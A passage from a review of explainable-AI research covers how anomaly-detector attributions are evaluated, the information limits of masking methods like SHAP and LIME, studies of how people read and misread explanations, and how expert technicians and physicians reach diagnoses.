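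Sipple and Youssef also checked 53 actual repairs of air-volume devices. Technicians recorded which part they had replaced or reconfigured, and an attribution counted as a success if it identified at least one reading associated with that part. For a failed damper, for example, it had to include the airflow or the airflow target. The attributions succeeded in 51 cases, or 96%. The technicians had made the other two repairs well after the device first failed.

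This evidence covers many more faults than the main tests and concerns real maintenance work. But the criterion is lenient, because it sets no minimum share of the blame and does not penalize an attribution for including irrelevant readings. An attribution that spread some blame over every reading would succeed all 53 times. Sipple and Youssef did not compare the result with SHAP, LIME or a random choice of readings.

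Both tests compare the output of the explanation function B with what technicians already knew about the fault. Nobody asked a technician to diagnose a fault from an attribution. The results therefore provide some evidence that the attributions point towards relevant readings, but no evidence about the interpretation function I.

### Limits on explaining by masking

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) suggests a reason why methods like LIME and SHAP can fail that is more general than noisy gradients. These methods repeatedly query the model with a random selection of inputs replaced by baseline values, then fit a simple formula that gives each input a fixed contribution. The paper treats this process as communication in Shannon's sense. The message is the true explanation, each masked query is one use of the channel, and the model's output is the signal that comes back.

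In the simplest case, the message is which k of the d inputs matter. If every set of k inputs is equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(d choose k) bits. With 12 inputs of which two matter, there are 66 possible pairs, so it takes about 6 bits. Each query can supply only a limited amount of information, called the capacity, so a reliable answer needs at least

number of queries = log₂(d choose k) / capacity

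If the explanation requires more bits per query than the capacity, the probability of error approaches 1 for any method as the problem grows. Below that limit, a method that tries every possible set of inputs will eventually succeed.

Karakaya and Ercetin tested this in a simulation with 12 inputs, two of which mattered. The exhaustive search began to succeed at close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. A regression like LIME's, which favours explanations with few inputs, needed more queries, and a regression like SHAP's, which estimates all 12 contributions, did worst.

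Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple artificial model that added up the brightness of the face. With 800 queries, the method located the face when it divided the picture into about 60 patches, but not when it treated some 10,000 pixels separately. With 300 queries, the quality of the map fell sharply as the number of patches approached the number of queries. The paper attributes this to the limit on information. But regression generally struggles when there are about as many unknowns as observations, so the experiment cannot show which limit was responsible. The practical advice to prefer a coarse map that the method can recover to a finer one that it can't is sound in either case.

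The theory also simplifies how models behave. Much of what Karakaya and Ercetin call noise is the part of the model's behaviour that a linear formula cannot fit. They treat this part as random, which they describe as the worst case, although real models are usually not random. The limit is therefore exact for their simplified channel but may be too pessimistic for a real model.

A shortage of queries probably doesn't explain the errors of SHAP and LIME in Sipple and Youssef's tests, because 12 readings allow only 4,096 masks and a computer could try them all. Karakaya and Ercetin's results with interacting inputs are more relevant, since their regressions kept making errors even without random noise. The two-reading detector shows why. Resetting the first reading alone raises the score by 0.36, the second alone by 0.01, and both together by 0.99. No pair of fixed contributions can match all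 three numbers. An anomaly detector is likely to behave this way whenever several readings are abnormal, because resetting one of them still leaves the device looking abnormal.

These limits of masking do not apply directly to Integrated Gradients. Each step along its path gives one derivative for every reading, whereas a masked query gives a single score. This is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients when the gradient is available, although the choice of baseline remains unresolved.

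### Testing agreement and faithfulness separately

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) used recordings of an industrial wood planer to measure separately how well explanations agreed with experts and how faithful they were to the detector. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal recordings. It rebuilds unfamiliar sounds badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. They trained a second version by hiding parts of each recording and having the network fill them in.

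Experts marked the seconds in which they could hear or see a problem, such as a stuck or broken board, in 46 anomalous recordings. To measure agreement, Elrashid and colleagues checked whether the peaks of each attribution fell within those seconds, and summarized the result as an F-score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted sound with the network's own rebuilt version, which should sound more normal, and ran the detector again:

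faithfulness = 1 − (error after replacement / error before)

If the error hardly changes, the highlighted sound had little effect on the detector, and the result is close to 0. Negative results count as 0.

The two measures favoured different methods. A plain gradient map on the network trained with hidden parts had the best F-score, 0.63. Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP were more faithful but less precise about when the problem occurred. A researcher who used only the experts' marks, as Sipple and Youssef did, would have preferred the gradient map and might have concluded that Integrated Gradients explained the detector less well.

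The most faithful method was the simplest, a map of where the network had rebuilt the recording badly. The test favors this method because the map highlights the places with the largest error, and the test measures how much replacing those places reduces the error. The two measures are also not completely independent, because in one version of the faithfulness test Elrashid and colleagues replaced only seconds that the experts had also marked. They had also left out recordings in which the problem was unclear, so the F-scores may be higher than they would be in everyday use.

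The network with the better explanations was slightly worse at detecting anomalies, with an average AUC of 0.86 against 0.89 over five training runs. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

Sipple and Youssef could run a similar test without labels by resetting the most-blamed readings to their baseline values and checking how far the score rises. In the two-reading example, resetting the first reading raises the score from 0.007 to 0.37, but resetting the second raises it only to 0.02. The straight-line attribution passes this test because it gives more blame to the first reading. The city-block path that resets the first reading first would fail it.

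## How a reader works out what an explanation says about the model

Even a perfectly faithful attribution is useless until someone reads it. The reader then makes two separate inferences that the word "interpretation" can blur together, one about what the model responded to and the other about what is wrong with the device or the patient.

In the valve case, the correct conclusion about the model is that the valve reading accounts for 74% of the difference in score between this observation and a normal one. The actual fault is a failing hot water supply. A technician can understand the percentage and still replace a working valve. Another might mistake 74% for the probability that the valve is broken, but still check the boiler because three other offices have complained of the cold.

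Sipple and Youssef's formula leaves out the inference about the model. Other researchers have studied that inference separately, mostly by showing people explanations and asking them what the model did or will do.

### Perceiving, comprehending, interpreting

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide the reading of an explanation into three stages. They call their account CUE, for Cognitive Understanding of Explanations. The reader perceives the display, comprehends what its parts stand for, and interprets it by connecting it to the model. A different property of the explanation supports each stage:

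- Legibility supports perception. A heatmap in red and blue with sharp edges is legible, whereas pale yellow on white is not.
- Readability supports comprehension. Most people can follow a decision tree with five layers, but not one with more than 20 nested branches.
- Interpretability supports interpretation. A rejected loan applicant learns something from hearing that their income was $5,000 below the threshold, and nothing from hearing that the output "reflects input patterns".

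The stages also require different knowledge. In one example, a network has classified a photograph as a tench, a freshwater fish, and the reader notices a red area in the middle of the heatmap. The reader must know how heatmaps use colour to comprehend the red area, but interpreting it requires what Labarta and colleagues call domain knowledge, by which they mainly mean knowledge of the network, its data and the method that produced the heatmap.

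This use of the phrase is unusual. In most writing about experts, it means knowledge of a subject such as lungs or heating systems. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may have very little of the knowledge that CUE requires at the last stage, far less than a programmer who has never read an X-ray. Interpretation in CUE ends with a conclusion about the model, before the expert's diagnostic reasoning begins.

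Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that real readers may not go through the stages in order, and may go back, change their goals or guess. CUE is probably most useful as a checklist of the places where reading can fail, because the failures need different remedies. Better colours can fix a pale heatmap, which is a problem much like Shannon's noise, but they won't help a reader who doesn't know how LIME differs from Integrated Gradients.

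### Three colour maps

To test CUE, Labarta and colleagues varied the colour map, the rule that turns scores into colours. They recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 78 reported a visual impairment, usually colour blindness. Each participant judged 16 images with heatmaps from a single attribution method, shown in three colour maps: BWR (blue, white and red), Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiencies. For each image, participants said whether the network's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficient the process felt.

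Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. They gave one of the two answers (presumably "correct") about 70% of the time when that answer was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong, so the heatmaps hardly helped them tell good predictions from bad ones.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between colour maps, or between people with and without impairments. The ratings did differ. The table gives the size of the gap between the two groups, where 0 means no difference and a positive number means a disadvantage for people with impairments:

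| Colour map | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues expected Cividis to narrow the gap. It did better than Coolwarm but worse than BWR, which was not designed for accessibility. The impaired group was small and mixed, so the result may not hold for any particular kind of impairment.

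Their conclusion that the results validate CUE is too strong. They used effort to measure perception and confidence to measure comprehension, but a task can feel hard at any stage, and a confident reader may not have understood the explanation. Accuracy was also so close to chance that it could hardly fall, so its stability cannot show whether poor legibility harms interpretation.

The study's question mixed the two inferences, because participants had to judge the picture as well as the network to say whether a prediction was correct. A network can base its label on a sensible part of a picture and still be wrong. The study is much better evidence that people's confidence in reading heatmaps is a poor indicator of their accuracy.

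### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation tests the inference about the model more directly. Participants see a case and an explanation, and predict the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used artificial curves so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each curve varied randomly over 200 points and had an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B), 30 points wide, somewhere along it. The "AI" classified each curve by this rule. A heatmap marked where the extra feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

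The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. For three of the four groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap sideways so that only part of it covered the true region:

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

The groups with 70% and 55% overlap did clearly worse than the group with perfect heatmaps. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. If real explanations have a similar threshold, a small improvement in faithfulness may make no difference to readers. However, moving one highlighted region sideways is only one of many ways an explanation can be wrong.

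Even perfect heatmaps helped only some of the 51 participants who saw them. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others stayed near chance. Twelve of those 23 could say that peaks and valleys made the difference, nine described a wrong pattern, and two gave none. Some of these last 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing.

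Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap, saying, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". In CUE's terms, they had perceived the colours but perhaps not comprehended that the colours pointed to something in the curve. Participants' own assessments were again a poor guide to their understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

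Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people make such predictions. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how a model would classify items such as wines, each described by five attributes. Some explanations were signed, with bars that pointed towards one label or the other. Others showed only how important each attribute was.

All the students roughly added up the bars when these were signed, but they used several strategies when the bars showed unsigned importance. Some remembered earlier wines that had similar values for the most important attributes. Some guessed the direction of each bar from experience and then added the bars up. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, such as "if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol, it's type 1". This is a mistake because it ignores how much vinegar taint or alcohol the wine has.

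Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 people online and fitted a cognitive model of memory and attention to each person's answers. When participants had unsigned importance scores, a strategy of ignoring the explanation best matched 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. These figures depend on the fitted model, since nobody observed the online participants' reasoning. With signed bars, a small neural network fitted the answers better than the cognitive model on a measure that penalizes complexity (21.3 against 25.7; lower is better).

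Good predictions from signed bars also show less understanding than they seem to, because a reader can often get the answer by adding up SHAP's contributions without knowing why alcohol counts in a wine's favour. Sipple and Youssef's shares of blame have no direction, so their technician has to work out the direction from the observed and expected values.

The best format for an explanation may depend on the model. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the same researchers compared two types of explanation with 340 participants. A list of weights helped more with wine, where the relationships were fairly linear, and a decision tree helped more with classifying mushrooms, where they were not. Participants found the tree's rules much harder to use from memory than on the screen.

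### Comparing the explanation with one's own

People usually bring more expectations to a photograph than Baer and colleagues' participants brought to the curves. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that readers start by assuming that an AI will decide as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction of the AI's answer towards the one whose map it most closely resembles.

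The theory uses Bayes' rule. Let x be the image, e the saliency map and c a class that the AI might have chosen. The reader's belief after seeing the map is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the classes under consideration. P(c | x) is the prior, the reader's belief before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is the probability that the reader would have given this map as the reason for choosing c. It depends on s, the similarity between the AI's map and the reader's own map for that class:

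p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]

The decay rate λ determines how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. This exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalize from one thing to another. If eᵢ is the value of pixel i in the AI's map and rᵢ its value in the reader's map, then

s = Σ eᵢrᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ rᵢ²),

which is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they highlight entirely different pixels.

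Here is an example with invented numbers. A reader sees a photograph of a toaster with a quill beside it, and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the AI answered "toaster" and a 0.3 probability that it answered "quill". The AI's saliency map mostly covers the quill. Its similarity to the map the reader would draw for "toaster" is 0.2, and its similarity to the one for "quill" is 0.8. Let λ be 5. The λ in front of the exponential is the same for both classes and cancels out, which leaves

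- toaster: 0.7 × exp(−5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.7 × 0.018 ≈ 0.013
- quill: 0.3 × exp(−5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.3 × 0.368 ≈ 0.110

The new probability of "toaster" is 0.013 / (0.013 + 0.110), or about 0.10. The map has almost reversed the reader's opinion. If λ were 1, the same map would lower the probability only to 0.56, and the reader would still expect "toaster".

### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which a standard network had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two labels, one of them always the true label, and chose the one they thought the network had given. A group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and the researchers used their answers as the prior. Another 46 people also saw saliency maps. The researchers estimated the maps that readers would have drawn by asking other people to outline the important regions for each label and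 averaging the outlines.

Without saliency maps, participants expected the network to give the true label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only a third of the photographs. They may have projected their own judgments onto the AI, or they may have believed that AI is usually right.

The maps raised participants' success in predicting the network's mistakes from about 33% to 47%, and lowered their success on its correct answers from about 86% to 83%. Even with a map, they predicted the mistakes slightly less well than a coin toss would have. An earlier paper from the same group, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), found a similar pattern with maps, whereas example images helped people recognize when the classifier was right.

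Across the 89 photographs, the correlation between the predicted and actual success rates was 0.86. Some of this correlation comes from the prior, so it is weaker evidence for the whole theory than it seems. Participants did far better on photographs that the network had classified correctly, with or without a map, so a formula that ignored the maps would also have predicted much of the variation. Yang and colleagues do not report the correlation for such a formula. They planned their other tests in advance, but not the analysis that produced the 0.86 correlation.

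The ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part of the theory at a time, say more about whether the comparison of maps matters. Each change made the predictions significantly worse:

- Using the prior alone raised the mean squared error by 0.014.
- Replacing the similarity measure with the total difference between pixels raised it by 0.005.
- Replacing the exponential with a symmetrical curve raised it by 0.015.

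The first result is good evidence that people used the maps roughly as the theory describes. The third is weaker than it looks, because the exponential curve was compared with an implausible alternative. A symmetrical curve treats similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 as equally good evidence, so in the toaster example it would leave the reader at 0.7. Doing better than that curve supports the idea that more similar maps are more persuasive, but does little to establish the exponential form.

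The formula doesn't account for how the software produced the map, so a faithful map and a misleading one that look alike will have the same effect on the reader, who treats both as if a person had drawn them. The theory therefore predicts what readers will believe, which may well be wrong. In the experiment, 33 of the 89 maps made participants worse at predicting the network. Designers could use the theory to find such maps before showing them to anyone, although they would first have to collect drawings from people. For a table of sensor readings, they would also need a new measure of similarity.

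### When the explanation conflicts with what the reader believes

Later studies address parts of the theory without retesting its formula. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls judging a saliency map by whether it matches one's expectations "explanation confirmation bias". The researchers noticed that they had done this themselves while preparing their study of text explanations, thinking highly of a map whenever it marked the words they would have marked.

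In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a mismatch between the reader's map and the AI's was useful because it warned people of a mistake. At work, such a mismatch may do harm. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors assess whether a newly unemployed person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. All the counsellors saw a model's risk score. The 79 at three of the job centres also saw six features picked out by SHAP, while the 77 at three other centres did not.

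Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature they held a conflicting belief about. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from others that mattered. The study covered only six job centres, so differences between them may have influenced the result.

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different inferences. Yang and colleagues asked what the network had answered, whereas Wan and colleagues checked what happened to the job seekers. A counsellor might correctly learn from SHAP that the model treats age differently than they would, and then give age too much weight in judging the job seeker.

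### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People who build models for a living also misread explanations. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often "misuse" interpretability tools and trust the results too much, according to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020). Yang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that practitioners can read too much into explanations, or underuse them because they lack context.

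Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, investigated how such misreadings arise among people with no training in machine learning. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit, using three explanations of one applicant's score. SHAP gave each feature's contribution. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest changes that would lead to a better score. A set of curves showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. (These are individual conditional expectation curves, or ICE.)

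The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when Xuan and colleagues asked about something an explanation did not show, the participants rarely noticed and usually worked out an answer anyway. Four of the nine used SHAP's contributions to decide whether raising a feature would raise the score. The contributions don't show this. For example, a model might score people with three loans lower than people with either one or five, so a negative contribution from having three loans doesn't show whether having more would raise or lower the score. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine ranked features by the shape or steepness of their curves.

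Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because they hide details of the method that a reader needs in order to judge what follows from them. The technician who reads 74% as the probability of a broken valve has the same problem. The number is easy to understand, but the technician misreads it by making a plausible guess about how it was produced.

Showing people all three explanations together did not reliably correct their mistakes. One participant had ranked the features from the curves, saw that SHAP gave a similar ranking, and took this as proof that the curves were a good way to rank features. Another found SHAP confusing and ignored it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first answer.

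These results are a warning for tools that display several explanations side by side. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines rules extracted from a model with attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP, so that experts can see where they disagree. Three specialists found it useful, but the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules with the attributions. Readers can also easily mistake a large square, which means that many rules refer to a range of values, for a sign that those values have a large effect on the prediction.

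Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation cannot answer their question, says why, and offers one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP or ICE explanations. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only pointed out the limits of the explanation, and some had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions without help. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants recognized the following share of those six:

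| | SHAP | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the full chatbot, people also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for SHAP. Being readier to answer "cannot tell" after repeatedly hearing about an explanation's limits could therefore explain only part of their improvement. Some of it may also come from extra practice, because they spent about six minutes longer on the study. Even after this training, they missed more than a third of the questions that their explanation could not answer.

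## How the expert forms a diagnosis

A technician who has read an attribution correctly knows which readings made the device look abnormal, but still has to find out what is wrong with it. The hot-water failure that Sipple and Youssef use as a practical example shows how much work remains. Their detector had learned from 50 identical air-volume devices. In each, hot water passing through a heat exchanger warms the air on its way to an office. A valve regulates the water, a damper regulates the air, and the controls adjust both to keep the room temperature between two limits.

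At 11:54 most of the blame was assigned to the valve, which had opened fully to make up for the cool water. Around noon the room began to cool and the device pushed more air into it, so by 12:24 the blame was split almost equally between the valve and the airflow.

A technician who did not know the cause would have to consider several conditions that can leave a valve fully open, such as these:

| Condition | Why the valve is fully open | What else to expect |
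|---|---|---|
| Damper stuck open | Too much air cools the room | Airflow well above its target from the start |
| Temperature sensor reads too low | The controls heat a room that is already warm | Warm air from the device; a thermometer in the room disagrees with the sensor |
| Valve stuck open | It cannot close | Warm air from the device and an overheated room |
| Blocked heat exchanger | Little heat reaches the air | Cool air from the device; neighbouring devices are normal |
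| Hot-water failure | The water has little heat to give | Cool air from the device; neighbouring valves are fully open too |

To use this table, the technician has to know how the controls react, which devices share a water supply, and how warm the air should be when the valve is wide open. Cool air is normal when a device is barely heating and indicates a fault only when the valve is open, so an attribution might give the air temperature very little blame even if the device measures it, as some of Sipple and Youssef's did.

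### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each condition c after a finding e:

P(c | e) = P(e | c) P(c) / Σ P(e | c′) P(c′),

where the sum runs over all the conditions under consideration. The following numbers are invented. The first column is how common each condition is among faulty devices, and the others are the chances of each finding if that condition is present.

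| Condition | Starting probability | 11:54 attribution | Cool air from the device | Neighbouring valves fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damper stuck open | 40% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Sensor reads too low | 25% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Valve stuck open | 15% | 80% | 5% | 2% |
| Blocked heat exchanger | 10% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Hot-water failure | 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

For the hot-water failure, the starting probability times the chance of the attribution is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The same products for all five conditions add up to 0.413, so the new probability is 0.08 / 0.413, or about 19%. Repeating the calculation for each finding in turn gives these rounded results:

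| Condition | After the attribution | After finding cool air | After checking the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damper stuck open | 2% | 2% | under 1% |
| Sensor reads too low | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Valve stuck open | 29% | 4% | under 1% |
| Blocked heat exchanger | 19% | 45% | 2% |
| Hot-water failure | 19% | 45% | 97% |

In this example the attribution is useful because it nearly rules out the damper, which was the most likely fault at the start. But it does little to distinguish the other four faults, and a technician who replaced the valve at that point would be wrong about seven times in ten. The technician finds the cause mainly through the two further checks.

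*The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* makes a related point about physicians, who decide what information to collect as well as which disease is most likely. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* proposes measuring the value of each test or question in bits. With the invented numbers, the technician has about 2.07 bits of uncertainty after seeing the attribution. Checking the air would remove 0.59 bits on average, and checking the neighbours 0.50. If the air turns out to be cool, checking the neighbours would then remove 0.69 bits on average, because it separates the two leading candidates. But if the neighbours' readings are on the same screen, it makes sense to look at them first because that takes less effort.

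The calculation assumes that exactly one of the five faults is present and that, for any given fault, the findings are independent of each other. The percentages add up to 100% even if the real fault is missing from the list, so a technician should reserve some probability for "something else".

A recognizable pattern is good evidence for a fault only if other faults rarely produce it. Chan, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Objectively Interpretable Fault Diagnosis for Time-Series Data in Grinding*, recorded an industrial grinder while its roller screws were deliberately out of adjustment, to imitate a failing roller. All 29 of these runs showed long red bars in the last quarter of an anomaly chart. Chan and colleagues suggest that other faults might have distinctive shapes too, but they acknowledge that this is speculative. They had recordings of only one fault, so they could not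 check whether other faults produce the same bars.

### Too few sensors and too late a look

One of the two lessons Sipple and Youssef draw from the hot-water failure is that a diagnosis will be ambiguous if the system has too few independent readings. The valve and the airflow both respond to the room temperature through the same controls, so an expert who sees both abnormal learns little more about the cause than from seeing one. Water temperature received none of the reported blame, presumably because the device did not measure it. A single thermometer on the supply pipe would probably have helped more than several extra readings from the controls.

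This ambiguity occurred in their separate test of attribution errors, where the failing temperature sensor produced much the same readings as the water failure. A technician who saw only these readings could easily confuse the two faults, although one requires a new sensor in the office and the other a trip to the boiler room.

Experts should also pay attention to the earliest abnormal observations, because a system's response can hide the original cause. By 12:24 the high airflow made a stuck damper look more plausible. Suppose a damper stuck open would produce the 12:24 attribution 40% of the time, instead of the 2% assumed for 11:54, and the other invented numbers stay the same. A technician who saw only the later attribution would then give the damper a probability of 28% and the hot water 14%. The two unsuccessful attributions among the 53 repairs are consistent with this, since technicians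 made both repairs late, but two cases are not much evidence.

Early attributions can also be unreliable. The shares of blame add up to the drop in the score, so when a fault has just begun and the drop is small, a minor disturbance can change the ranking. The order in which readings become abnormal also depends on how quickly each part of the system reacts. A valve can open within minutes, while a furnished room cools slowly. In the hot-water case, even the earliest attribution pointed to the valve. Early observations are less confusing than later ones, but interpreting them still requires someone who knows what makes a valve open.

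### How physicians reach a diagnosis

Most research on expert diagnosis concerns physicians. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, describes how this research began in the early 1970s, when groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced clinicians and students examine people trained to present an illness. One group asked participants to think aloud, and the other played back a video and asked what they had been thinking. Within a few minutes, participants came up with several possible diagnoses, then used the rest of the examination to test them.

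Students also formed hypotheses early. The experts did not produce more hypotheses or produce them faster, but their hypotheses were better, and the accuracy of a clinician's early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Success on one case weakly predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Norman concludes that expertise depends much more on knowledge of the particular problem than on a general reasoning skill. This suggests that, for the technician, a course in logical fault-finding would be a poor substitute for knowing how heating systems fail.

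The clinician first forms a hypothesis that would account for the findings, a step philosophers call abduction, or inference to the best explanation. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* describes the rest of the cycle. The clinician uses deduction to work out what else should be true if the hypothesis is correct, then induction to compare these expectations with new evidence and keep, revise or drop the hypothesis. In the heating example, the technician guesses that the hot water has failed, infers that the neighbours' valves should be open, and checks them. The attribution can prompt the guess, but the technician has to know the building to predict the state of the neighbours' valves.

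Experts do not always go through these steps. In 1985, Christine McGuire, quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, doubted that the clinicians in the early studies were testing hypotheses at all. She argued that a diagnosis that "pops" into someone's head within moments comes from a process closer to pattern matching. *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) offers a compromise in which clinicians recognize easy cases and generate and test hypotheses for difficult ones. Which cases are easy depends on the clinician. An experienced technician might think of the boiler as soon as three valves on one floor open together, while a new technician has to work it out.

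Recognition can rely on the wrong features. In an experiment Norman helped run, trainee doctors studied recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Half saw a recording of a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw one in an 80-year-old woman. Later, they all saw an ambiguous recording from a 55-year-old banker with a different condition. Accuracy was 46% among those who had not seen the earlier banker and 23% among those who had. Age and occupation were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the resemblance probably influenced the trainees without their noticing.

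Experts need not avoid recognition. Norman describes an observational study in which recognition was associated with ten times greater success than hypothesis testing, but this may be because people recognize the cases they find easy. Experiments found smaller effects. Medical students who relied on recognition diagnosed skin conditions about as accurately as students who first listed the features. In a later study, students who began with recognition and then checked the features systematically were about 10% more accurate. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* also found that kidney specialists and trainees did better when they analyzed their first ideas.

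Knowledge of mechanisms seems to matter most when recognition fails. A technician who understands why cool water makes a valve open doesn't need to have seen that failure before to diagnose it. Expert clinicians rarely mention basic science when they explain routine cases, but Norman found that in very difficult cases, kidney specialists used much more of it than novices and were much more successful. In another experiment, students learned either the probabilities of various symptoms or the mechanisms that cause them. Both groups did equally well at first, but after a week those who had learned the mechanisms were ahead by about 10%.

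Diagnosticians do not usually make calculations like those in the tables above. Elstein and Schwarz stress that Bayes' rule is a standard for how people should revise their opinions, not a description of how they do. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 553 primary-care practitioners overestimated the probability of disease before and after test results, and *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a similar result for 414 physicians in Istanbul. A tool that displayed a reliable probability for each fault could therefore supply something that experts find hard to estimate and that an attribution does not provide.

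Two of the errors that Elstein and Schwarz describe are particularly relevant to a technician watching a screen. People can commit to an early hypothesis and then find it harder to reconsider the problem, and they tend to give more weight to later information. The first error would keep the technician's attention on the valve, and the second would give the 12:24 attribution more weight than the 11:54 one, contrary to Sipple and Youssef's advice. However, nobody had established how common such errors are, and Elstein and Schwarz believed that expert clinicians are right in most cases.

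### Exemplars, similarity and contrast

Sipple and Youssef base their use of exemplars on the idea that people classify things by their similarity to remembered examples. They add the finding that people understand an explanation better if it compares what happened with something that did not happen, which is why the screen shows the valve's expected position next to its actual one.

The research on physicians supports using examples to explain a fault, but suggests that normal examples are not enough. Physicians recognize a disease with the help of previous cases of it, whereas Sipple and Youssef's exemplars are all normal. These exemplars can help explain why a device looks faulty, but the technician also needs to know why the fault would be a water failure rather than a sensor failure. A comparison with normal operation cannot settle that, because both faults differ from normal in much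 the same way.

One addition could be to show the most similar past failures and the repairs that fixed them. Sipple and Youssef already had 53 labelled repairs, so such data can be obtained. But the experiment with the banker suggests a risk. If the closest past case is similar only because it happened at the same hour or in the same building, it could lead the technician to the wrong fault. A distance measure treats every reading alike unless someone decides which ones help distinguish the faults.

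### The simplest meaningful distinction

Broniatowski bases his account of interpretation on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory which holds that people remember information in several forms at once. The verbatim form is precise, such as "74%". The gist is the essential meaning, and it can be categorical ("some risk" or "no risk") or ordinal ("more risk" or "less risk"). When people make a decision, they prefer the least precise form that still distinguishes between their options.

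*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) illustrates this with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, although the gamble is worth $390,000 more on average. Yet many also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent under standard decision theory, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. In terms of gist, the first choice is between some money for sure and possibly no money. In the second, both options might pay nothing, so people turn to the next simplest distinction and choose more money over less.

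In Broniatowski's antibiotic example, the gist of a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help and may do harm. This judgment connects the number to values that aren't in the model's coefficients, namely that recovery is good and that side effects and resistant bacteria are bad.

Decision theory can show how much depends on them. Let p be the probability of a bacterial infection. If an antibiotic brings a benefit when the infection is bacterial and only harm when it is not, prescribing is worthwhile when

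benefit / harm > (1 − p) / p.

At a probability of 10%, the benefit has to be more than 9 times the harm, and at 5%, more than 19 times. A healthy adult might fall below this threshold and a frail patient above it, even if the model's estimate is the same for both.

Fuzzy-trace theory suggests that physicians reach such decisions in a simpler way. One physician may see a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection as "virtually nil" and send the patient home. Another may see it as "some chance of a bacterial infection" and decide it is better to be safe than sorry. Broniatowski accepts that an expert might reasonably do either. This flexibility makes the theory realistic, but it also means that a researcher cannot predict from the number alone which gist a physician will form. To predict the decision, the researcher also has to know something about the patient and the physician's priorities.

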